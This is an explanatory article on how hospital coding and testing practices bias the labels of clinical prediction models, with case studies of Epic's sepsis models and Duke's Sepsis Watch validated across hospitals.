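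Guo and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the coding gap. First, the hospitals are in different countries, and US hospitals have a financial reason to code additional illnesses, as the first section described. Second, Stanford's records were in a common research format and SickKids' were in its own, so the researchers searched for codes differently at each hospital. Three clinicians checked the results at Stanford and one did at SickKids. If the SickKids search missed some codes, the hospital would appear not to have recorded them.

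Large differences also exist within one country. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared German hospitals' codes for severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with a review of patients' charts. Label sensitivity, the share of true cases that were coded, ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across hospitals, with a median of 25.6%. The share of codes that were correct ranged from 64.6% to 98.8%, but chance could explain that variation.

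### From label sensitivity to calibration

A short formula connects these coding rates to a model's calibration. Let p(x) be the true probability that a patient with characteristics x is ill. Let se be a hospital's label sensitivity and sp its label specificity, the share of people without the illness whose records correctly show none. A patient can acquire a code by being ill and having the hospital record it, which has probability se · p(x), or by being well and receiving a code in error, which has probability (1 − sp) · (1 − p(x)). Adding the two gives:

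P(recorded | x, hospital) = se · p(x) + (1 − sp) · (1 − p(x))

A model trained on a hospital's codes learns the left side. Suppose that patients have a true risk of 10% at both hospital A and hospital B, that A records 60% of cases and B records 20%, and that neither writes false codes. The model trained at A predicts 6%. At B, 2% of the patients have a code. The calibration intercept at B is:

ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.06 / 0.94) = −3.89 + 2.75 = −1.14

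The model's predictions are too low, since 10% of the patients are ill and the calibration intercept against the truth is +0.55. An analyst who has only B's records would conclude that the predictions are three times too high, and recalibrating to those records would push them further from the truth.

The calibration slope can be wrong in the same way. Suppose some patients have a true risk of 50%, the model predicts 30% for them, and B records 10%. When the slope is fitted to both kinds of patient, it is 0.89 against B's records, which suggests that the predictions are too extreme, but 1.15 against the true risks, which means that they are not extreme enough.

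The model's measured discrimination differs little between the hospitals, despite the difference in recording. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill at both hospitals and that the model has a true AUROC of 0.80. At hospital B, about 8% of the patients without a code are missed cases, and the model ranks these against the coded cases no better than chance. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.78 at B, compared with 0.79 at A.

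False codes matter most for rare conditions. The children's hospitals had an average sensitivity of 0.20 and an average specificity of 0.984. At those averages, if 2% of patients have a condition, true cases contribute 0.4 percentage points to the recorded rate and false codes contribute 1.6. The total of 2.0% matches the true rate, but four in five coded patients do not have the condition, and four in five patients who have it lack a code.

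### What the records can and cannot separate

B's recorded rate of 2% is equally consistent with a true risk of 10% and a sensitivity of 20%, or a true risk of 4% and a sensitivity of 50%. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, prove that this ambiguity is general when no one without the condition is coded as having it. The recorded rate is then the product of true risk and sensitivity, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the records unchanged.

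PURPLE, a method developed for groups such as women and men, can sometimes recover the ratio between two groups' illness rates when the rates themselves can't be recovered. It also applies to hospitals if its assumptions hold. Suppose that 10% of hospital A's patients and 30% of hospital B's are high-risk, with a true risk of 50%, and the rest have a true risk of 10%. Then 14% of A's patients and 22% of B's are ill. If A records illness in 8.4% of its patients and B in 4.4%, B's rate appears to be about half of A's.

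The records show that high-risk patients are five times as likely as low-risk patients to have a code at both hospitals. If low-risk patients count as 1 and high-risk patients as 5, the average is 1.4 at A and 2.2 at B, so the true illness rate at B is 1.57 times the rate at A. Patients in the same risk group are three times as likely to have a code at A as at B, so label sensitivity at A is three times that at B.

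Shanmugam and Pierson tested the method on real hospital visits to which they had added simulated diseases, and it recovered the ratio more accurately than existing methods. The method depends on patients with the same characteristics having the same true risk in both groups. Two checks can expose some violations of this assumption. The method should fit the records as well as a more flexible model does, and it should be well calibrated to the records of each group. Neither check can detect a true risk that is higher by the same factor for every patient in one group. If every patient at B were 1.5 times as likely to be ill as a patient at A with the same record, the data would look exactly as if B were better at coding.

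The method also requires that all cases within a hospital have the same chance of receiving a diagnosis code. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) could test this directly in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, because UK Biobank, a large British health study, had analysed every participant's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor wanted a test. They linked the results of 186,449 participants to their medical records. Of those with results in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The equivalent figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

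The gaps followed a pattern. Using only information from before enrolment, such as age and recent contact with doctors, the researchers sorted participants in the diabetes range by their predicted chance of having a record. The share with a record rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest. Part of that rise probably comes from the extra care that follows a diagnosis. Doctors were also more likely to record severe cases. Among people with initially unrecorded anaemia, they recorded it within five years in 23% of the mildest cases and 54% of the most severe.

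More testing would not have closed all of the gap, because most unrecorded participants had another test in primary care later. Within a year of the first abnormal result, 81% of those in the diabetes range had a diagnosis or treatment on record, but only 37% of those with reduced kidney function and 38% of those with anaemia did. Label sensitivity therefore depends on the disease and the patient as well as the institution, so a single figure for a hospital is an approximation.

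### Patients nobody tested

A hospital's label sensitivity depends on several steps, including testing and coding. If hospital A tests 75% of the people with a disease and codes 80% of the cases it finds, it records 60% of all cases. If hospital B tests 40% and codes half of the cases it finds, it records 20%. Separating the steps matters because researchers have to decide how to handle untested patients, which is the problem of selective labels.

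Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical records and 100 of them are ill, so the true risk is 10%. Doctors test 300, and because they notice things that the record leaves out, the 300 include 75 of the ill patients. A researcher who counts untested patients as healthy would estimate the risk at 7.5%, while one who leaves them out would estimate it at 25%.

Statisticians often correct for missing patients by giving more weight to those who resemble them. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the idea to a model that moves to a new hospital. They estimate its error there without any outcomes from the new hospital, using only the characteristics of its patients. In the simplest version, each tested patient at the training hospital gets this weight:

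weight = (how common such patients are at the new hospital ÷ how common they are at the training hospital) × (1 ÷ the chance that the training hospital tests such a patient)

If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, and the training hospital tests half of these patients, they get a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. The preferred version first predicts the model's error for every patient at the new hospital, then uses the weighted patients to correct those predictions. This makes the estimate less sensitive to small mistakes in either the predictions or the weights.

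They tested the method on records from US intensive care units. They trained a model on patients at hospital 208, a large non-teaching hospital in the South, and estimated its error at three others. Hospital 443 had younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 had more White patients, and hospital 283 had older patients. The inputs were 26 variables covering demographics, body size and type of unit.

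In the first experiment the researchers simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answer. They gave older patients a higher risk and a lower chance of a test. Correcting for both the difference in patients and the missing tests gave the least biased estimates at all three new hospitals. Correcting only for the difference in patients overestimated the error, and the bias grew as testing depended more on age. Correcting only for missing tests worked at hospital 208 but not elsewhere. The combined method's advantage was smaller when they measured the typical size of the mistakes. One of the single corrections did about as well as the combined method at hospital 443, the other did so at hospital 199, and the results for hospital 283 were too uncertain to rank the methods.

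The second experiment used real laboratory outcomes, which were known only for patients whose doctor had ordered the test. The outcomes were high levels of BNP (a sign of strain on the heart), troponin and creatine kinase (signs of muscle damage, including to the heart), and low blood oxygen. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at 199, correcting only for missing tests gave a clearly lower error than correcting for both problems. In several other cases the methods agreed. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so the experiment shows that the choice of correction can change the result, but it can't show which result is right.

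The 1,000-patient example is the method's weak point because it assumes that, among patients with the same 26 characteristics, who gets tested is as good as random. Doctors order a BNP test because a patient is breathless or has swollen legs, and none of the 26 characteristics covers these symptoms. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that influenced both testing and outcome, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

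Their measure was also the average absolute error, which can be lower for a miscalibrated prediction than for a calibrated one. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, predicting 10% gives an average error of 0.18, while predicting zero gives 0.10. The method can use other measures, and squared error would be a better choice for a hospital that cares about calibration.

### Care at another institution

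Hospital records also miss outcomes that happen elsewhere. If a patient is discharged from one hospital and readmitted to another, the first hospital's records show no readmission. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, a Duke University dissertation, uses "observability" to mean the share of true outcomes that the records capture, which is the same as label sensitivity.

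Yan estimated observability, the share of readmissions that a hospital's own records capture, for patients with kidney failure readmitted within 30 days of a stay at Duke's three hospitals in North Carolina. Medicare covers these patients at any age, so its claims should show their readmissions to any hospital. Yan compared 5,564 hospital stays at Duke with 53,009 in the state's Medicare claims, reweighting the claims until the patients resembled Duke's on up to 270 characteristics, including age, length of stay and diagnoses. The reweighted claims gave an estimated readmission rate of 27.4% for Duke's patients. Duke's own records showed 25.1%, for an observability of 91.6% (95% confidence interval 86.6% to 98.0%).

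That loss is modest but uneven across groups. Duke captured an estimated 98.0% of men's readmissions and 83.9% of women's. It captured an estimated 92.6% for Black patients, 79.9% for White patients and 57.2% for Hispanic patients. The Hispanic estimate rests on only 93 stays, and its confidence interval runs from 31% to 84%. If it is correct, the records show a readmission rate of 15% for a group whose true rate is 26%, and a model trained on them would learn the lower rate.

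Duke's stays date from 2015 to 2022 and the claims from 2014 to 2018, so only the Duke data include pandemic years. If readmissions changed during the pandemic, the estimate includes that change.

Yan also shows by simulation that checks against the records can mislead. In one case, a patient's group affected only whether the hospital saw the outcome, not the outcome itself. Without the group as an input, the model's calibration against the records differed between the groups by 0.37. Adding the group cut the difference to 0.002, but it also made the model treat the groups unequally when compared with the truth. Using the hospital's name as an input can do the same harm, as the earlier two-hospital example showed.

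A developer may know only some of the reasons people end up in a hospital's data. For such cases, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate an upper limit on the model's error in the wider population instead of a corrected estimate. For example, income, education and disability might influence who attends a hospital, while national data give full details only for income and education. The method would then reweight patients by income and education, and assume the least favourable value of disability for each.

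The method looks for the remaining causes among the variables in the hospital's own data, using national averages as a guide. It cannot find a cause that the hospital never recorded. It also treats the recorded outcome as correct, so it does not help when a hospital misses diagnoses.

### Diagnoses that come late

When a disease gets worse over time, the stage at which doctors find it is a clue to how hard they looked for it. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) bases its correction on this clue, using a hidden Markov model with three states: no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period, a patient may move to the next state and may have a test. The patient's state is hidden unless a test reveals it.

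Suppose that early disease becomes late in 10% of patients in each period. If doctors test 10% of early patients per period, they find roughly half of the cases while they are still early. If they test 5%, they find about a third. The model uses many patients' test results to estimate how often each group is tested and how many cases remain undiagnosed. It then calculates the chance that each person would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group. The researchers fill in some of the missing diagnoses at random with those probabilities and train an ordinary risk model on the completed labels.

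They applied this to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants, of whom 3,524 were diagnosed within five years. About four in five of those diagnoses came at a late stage. Diabetes made the largest difference to testing. People with it had 10.4 times the odds of a urine test for kidney damage in any six months. Women had lower odds of testing than men (odds ratio 0.69), and participants who were not White had higher odds than White participants (1.49). Jeong and colleagues similarly found that doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white and more deprived participants, so it isn't safe to assume that missing labels always hide illness in disadvantaged groups.

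The researchers report calibration as the ratio of observed to expected cases, where 1 is perfect and a higher ratio means the predictions are too low. For people without diabetes, the ratio was 1.55 for the ordinary model and 1.01 for the corrected model. This result is weaker than it looks because the "observed" cases included diagnoses that the hidden Markov model had filled in, so the corrected model was partly tested against the source of its own corrections.

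The simulations are better evidence, because the true disease was known. In them, the correction improved the ratio in the under-tested group from 1.34 to about 1.0. When the tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, it improved the ratio only from 1.33 to 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the under-tested group, the corrected model overestimated that group's risk, with a ratio of 0.90. A disease that progresses quickly and a hospital that tests rarely both produce late diagnoses, so they are hard to tell apart in the records.

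### The assumptions behind each correction

Every correction replaces missing information with an assumption. The table lists the main ones, and what the data used for the correction cannot confirm.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the data cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Shanmugam and Pierson: ratio of illness between groups | No false codes; every case in a group has the same chance of a code; patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both groups | Whether one group is sicker by a constant factor |
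| Ulichney and Coston: error at a new hospital | Testing depends only on recorded characteristics; these predict the outcome equally at both hospitals; every kind of patient has some chance of a test and appears at the training hospital | The first two assumptions |
| Yan: share of outcomes captured | The outside data are complete; both datasets contain every factor that affects the outcome and differs between them | Whether an important factor is missing |
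| Liu and colleagues: worst-case error | The hospital's data include every cause of selection; no kind of patient is absent altogether | Whether an unrecorded cause exists |
| Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues: diagnoses under equal testing | The disease never improves and progresses equally fast in everyone; tests are always right; late disease is equally easy to find in all groups | Whether late diagnoses come from rare testing or fast progression |

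Only the method for estimating error at a new hospital has been tried across hospitals, and that trial had no true outcomes for the untested patients. The other methods could in principle treat a hospital as a group, but the assumption of equal risk would be harder to defend because hospitals attract different patients for reasons that may not be in the record.

Testing everybody removes the need for most of these assumptions. Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank to compare models trained on recorded diagnoses with models of the same type, using the same inputs, trained on blood results from enrolment. If a clinic tested the highest-scoring 10% of people without a diagnosis, the diagnosis-trained models would find 23% to 29% fewer people with results in the disease range than the models trained on blood results. These figures are for gradient boosting, a common machine-learning method.

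Later diagnoses were a poor basis for choosing between models. For anaemia, the gradient-boosting model that best predicted who would get a diagnosis was the worst at identifying who already had low haemoglobin. Some of the new diagnoses were also for illnesses people already had. Among people first recorded as having diabetes in the year after enrolment, 48% had a blood result in the diabetes range at enrolment.

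A single blood test is also an imperfect label. UK Biobank retested some participants in 2012 and 2013. Among those whose first result was in the anaemia range and who still had no diagnosis, only 26% were in that range on the retest, so many apparently missed cases may have been temporary.

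## A sepsis score trained elsewhere and used at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and prompt antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival. Guo and colleagues could check codes for anaemia or high potassium against a blood test, but *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) points out that sepsis has no such test. Doctors infer it from signs such as fever, a fast heartbeat and failing kidneys, each of which has other causes. Any sepsis label therefore depends on a rule that somebody wrote, and most of the rules in use depend partly on what doctors did.

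Epic Systems sells the record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. The first version of its sepsis model ran inside that software at hundreds of hospitals, and 125 health care organisations were still using that version in May 2025, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### How Epic defined a case

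The model is a penalised logistic regression, which shrinks predictor weights to limit overfitting. It uses the same weights at every hospital. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. It has about 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, earlier hospital visits and medication orders. About every 15 to 20 minutes, it returns a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of sepsis. Epic suggests that hospitals send an alert when the score reaches a threshold between 5 and 8.

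University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic labelled cases as sepsis in its training data if hospitals had billed them as sepsis. Epic set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, concluded that Epic had built it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

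In the ten German hospitals studied in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, the share of true cases in which the chart named sepsis ranged from 29% to 71.7%. Coders often missed the cases that the chart did not name, but they caught the most severe cases more reliably. Of the patients with a code for severe sepsis, 41.9% died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all the patients whom chart reviewers judged to have it. If coding at Epic's three health systems was similar, the model learned mainly from severe, well-documented sepsis, for which clinicians least need a warning.

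Medication orders also tie the model's inputs to doctors' actions, which can cause what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, blood cultures (which look for bacteria) and a test for lactate (which rises when tissues run short of oxygen). At 10:20 the model recalculates with the antibiotic order among its inputs, and the score passes the threshold. At 10:55 the test results come back and the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 10:55 records a 35-minute warning, although the doctor had already started treatment.

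The weight on an antibiotic order also reflects how freely doctors prescribed antibiotics at the three health systems that supplied the training data. At a hospital where doctors prescribe them more freely, the same weight would raise the scores of more patients who do not have sepsis.

### Michigan's validation

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published an external validation at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had supplied none of the training data. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers defined sepsis using criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rather than billing codes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

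The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Doctors had given timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped. That is about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert, calculated from the published percentages.

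Wong and colleagues also called the model's calibration poor, which HealthDay reports without giving an intercept or slope. Comparing how often patients with high scores had sepsis in Colorado and Michigan gives some idea of the problem. Bennett and colleagues had tested the same model at five Colorado hospitals in 2017, on 8,206 hospitalisations, using a sepsis billing code as the label. By that label, 44% of patients whose score reached 5 had sepsis. At Michigan, 12% of patients whose score reached 6 had sepsis.

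Part of that difference arises because 18% of hospitalisations in Colorado had the sepsis label, compared with 7% at Michigan. The published figures imply nearly the same specificity at both, about 0.81 and 0.83. If Colorado's sensitivity and specificity had held at Michigan, 20% of the flagged patients there would have had sepsis. The rest of the fall, from 20% to 12%, comes from sensitivity dropping from 0.66 to 0.33. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ by a point and Bennett and colleagues counted alerts at any time in the stay, including those after doctors had acted.

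### Scores before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis by the CDC or Medicare criteria. For each hospitalisation, they took the model's highest score before a cutoff, and they varied only the cutoff. In the strictest test, the cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

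| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its alerts were right 5% of the time, about the rate of sepsis among all patients. The orders came before the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of cases, so for most patients this row covers the only period in which the doctor could learn something new from an alert.

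The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted scores only up to the first blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted up to the first order for fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, but they give fluids for many reasons.

Kamran and colleagues suggest that AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 because the model may rely on doctors' orders, or because it may have less data early in a stay. Patients who developed sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when doctors first acted, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model would therefore probably have lost about 0.09, and the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic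 model relied on doctors' actions.

The method also makes the Epic model look slightly worse than it is. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria five hours after admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far more chances to record a high score. Taking each patient's highest score therefore tends to inflate the scores of patients without sepsis, which may be why the AUROC fell below 0.5. The model still performs poorly after allowing for this, but an AUROC of 0.47 is not evidence that high scores indicate a lower risk.

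Alerts also came late elsewhere. In Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. For half of the patients with sepsis who had an alert, the alert came after onset. It appeared on screen only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so its timing depended on when that happened.

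The alerts in Houston were live, which further complicates the data. Ostermayer and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients with orders for a blood culture and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that an alert may have prompted those orders. An alert could therefore have helped a patient meet the definition of sepsis used to judge whether the alert was correct.

### Epic's defence

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the Michigan researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital does before going live. It said the alert threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have helped to identify the 183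 patients.

The threshold explains some of the false alarms but not the AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%. A later study compared the model with simple checklists on data from 2019 and 2020, and found that the model was more accurate at its highest thresholds but missed more cases and gave later warnings. This time, Becker's Hospital Review reports, Epic objected that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. Both objections may be fair, but changing the threshold can only reduce false alarms by increasing missed cases, or the reverse.

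Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) states that predictive models need analysis and tuning in each setting, and that the company gives every health system a tool to check the sepsis model on its own patients. Epic also argues that hospitals using the model have achieved better results. At MetroHealth, a public health system in Ohio, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to care in which staff could also see the model's warning. In Siwicki's interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's director of nursing informatics said that patients with sepsis in the warning group received antibiotics almost an hour faster, had shorter stays and lived longer. Another study, at Prisma Health in South Carolina, associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no improvement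 in the time to antibiotics.

The MetroHealth result is compatible with a weak model. A team of doctors and pharmacists responded to the warnings, and a reminder can speed up the first dose even when someone already suspects sepsis. The result therefore does not show that the model finds cases doctors have missed.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He objected that billing codes are imprecise, because hospitals and even departments bill differently, and that they do not identify what matters to patients or health systems.

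Michigan's label depends less on billing, but it still depends on doctors' decisions. The CDC definition counts only patients who have had a blood culture and antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis no doctor suspects. The Medicare definition can include these patients based on abnormal vital signs and evidence of organ damage, but some of that evidence comes from laboratory tests that a doctor has to order. Patients whom doctors treat early and successfully may never meet either definition, and if the model had flagged them, they would count as false alarms.

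Formal definitions can also set the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research. A model that accurately predicts Sepsis-3 onset could therefore alert clinicians too late to help.

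### The label or the patients

Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 come from different labels and different patients. No published comparison starts from Epic's original setting and changes only one of the two, but several studies hold one roughly constant.

The Colorado study comes closest to testing the score on new patients with the old label, because Bennett and colleagues also used billing codes. Their AUROC was 0.73, 0.03 to 0.10 below Epic's figures. The difference can't be attributed to the patients alone, because Colorado's coders may have recorded sepsis differently and the study's list of codes may not have matched Epic's.

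A comparison of nine hospitals in one network, covering more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, gives better evidence that a hospital's mix of patients affects the model's performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. The model's weights were the same at every hospital, so the differences in performance must come from the patients or from how each hospital tests and records them. The comparison can't separate these two causes, because a hospital that orders more cultures and lactate tests will also find more sepsis.

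The Michigan data are more informative about the effect of the label because the hospital and its patients stayed the same. When scores were counted only up to the onset of sepsis instead of up to discharge, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62, a much larger change than the one between Epic's hospitals and Colorado's. The Houston study shows a similar effect on alerts. The PPV of the same 7,183 alerts was 7.6% if an alert was correct only when sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4% if it was correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the visit or stay. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94 on one set of patients, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used.

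The 0.87 also makes it less likely that Michigan's patients were harder to rank, because with all scores counted, the model separated them better than Epic had reported for its own data. Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore probably comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset, and a smaller part from the patients. It is still unclear how much comes from who counts as a case and how much from when the case begins. Finding out would require scoring Michigan's patients against Michigan's own billing codes, with the onset set at the first clinical action, as Epic did.

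### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used a different model, Sepsis Watch, since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which suits data that arrive over time, and Duke trained it on its own patients from October 2014 to December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency visits in 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two freestanding. At Duke it had been 0.88 on held-out patients and 0.94 on patients from a later period, so the model seems to have performed as well at Summa as at Duke.

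The preprint of the same study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, explains the label. A patient had sepsis if three things were true at once:

- at least two abnormal results among temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white-cell count;
- an order for a blood culture;
- a sign of organ damage, such as low blood pressure or high creatinine (a marker of poor kidney function).

The researchers used a sepsis definition that Duke had already developed, whereas the Michigan researchers had replaced Epic's definition with a different one. Sepsis Watch was therefore tested on new patients without a change of label, and its steady AUROC is consistent with the view that the change of label caused most of the Epic model's drop in performance.

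Several features of the test make the comparison less favourable to Sepsis Watch than it appears. Most of the label consists of vital signs and laboratory values that are also inputs to the model. If a patient already has a fever, a fast heartbeat and high creatinine, the only missing element is the blood culture, so the model has to predict whether a doctor will order one. The researchers counted scores until a patient met the criteria, even if a doctor had already acted, so the closest equivalent for Epic's model is the middle row of the Michigan table. They also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival.

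The patients also differed, since the Michigan study covered people in hospital beds while the Ohio study included everyone who came to an emergency department and stayed at least an hour. Many of the Ohio patients had complaints that look nothing like sepsis, and a model can easily rank these below the true cases. A high AUROC can therefore mean little in such a setting. Green, one of the stand-alone departments, had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.960. But with the threshold set so that one alert in five was correct, the model caught only 27% of cases there, compared with 61% to 76% at the other three departments.

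Valan and colleagues describe no retraining. The only local adaptation they consider is choosing a threshold for each site, which they recommend doing after a silent trial in which clinicians review the flagged patients without the alerts affecting care. The model performed similarly for Black and White patients.

They evaluated ranking and alerts but did not report a calibration intercept, slope or curve. Their figures for the largest department still allow a check of calibration. At a threshold of 0.6, sepsis followed one alert in five within 12 hours. If the score were a calibrated probability of sepsis in that period, it would have followed at least three in five. At a threshold of 0.1, sepsis followed 2.1% of alerts, and a calibrated score would have given at least 10%. Sepsis Watch kept its ability to rank patients in Ohio, but a doctor there could not take a score of 0.6 to mean a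 60% chance of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

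## A sepsis score retrained at each hospital

In Ohio, Sepsis Watch used weights trained at Duke. Epic instead lets each hospital retrain version 2 of its sepsis model, released in 2022, on the hospital's own past patients. The training label for version 2 is a clinical definition of sepsis instead of a billing code. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, said that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition" and that the new label matches the international consensus. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

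### How version 2 works

Version 2 replaces version 1's fixed weights with a gradient-boosted tree model. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and assigns a value to each resulting group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. The combined model can capture interactions that fixed weights cannot, such as a fast heartbeat mattering more when blood pressure is low. Epic began with 900 candidate variables and kept 66, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Like version 1, version 2 gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

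The label is Sepsis-3, which requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. In the four-system validation by Wong and colleagues, infection counted as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture of a body fluid and the patient had received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. Organ dysfunction is a rise of two or more points on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. By this definition, a patient with failing organs does not have sepsis unless a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics.

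At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, Epic fixed the model's architecture, inputs and training settings. Local staff matched each input to its equivalent in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from January to May 2023. Wong and colleagues consider the use of antibiotics as an input to be one of version 1's flaws, and they think Epic addressed those flaws. However, Dutta and colleagues list medicines among the inputs, so some information about treatment may still reach the model.

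### Four health systems

Wong and colleagues, including several researchers from the 2021 Michigan study of version 1, tested version 2 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland, all of which had retrained it. Each site's data begin when it switched its live alerts from version 1 to version 2. The researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

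| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
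| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was about a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis.

Retraining did not put the scores on a common scale. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and a larger share at Emory. A hospital therefore has to choose its own threshold even after training its own model.

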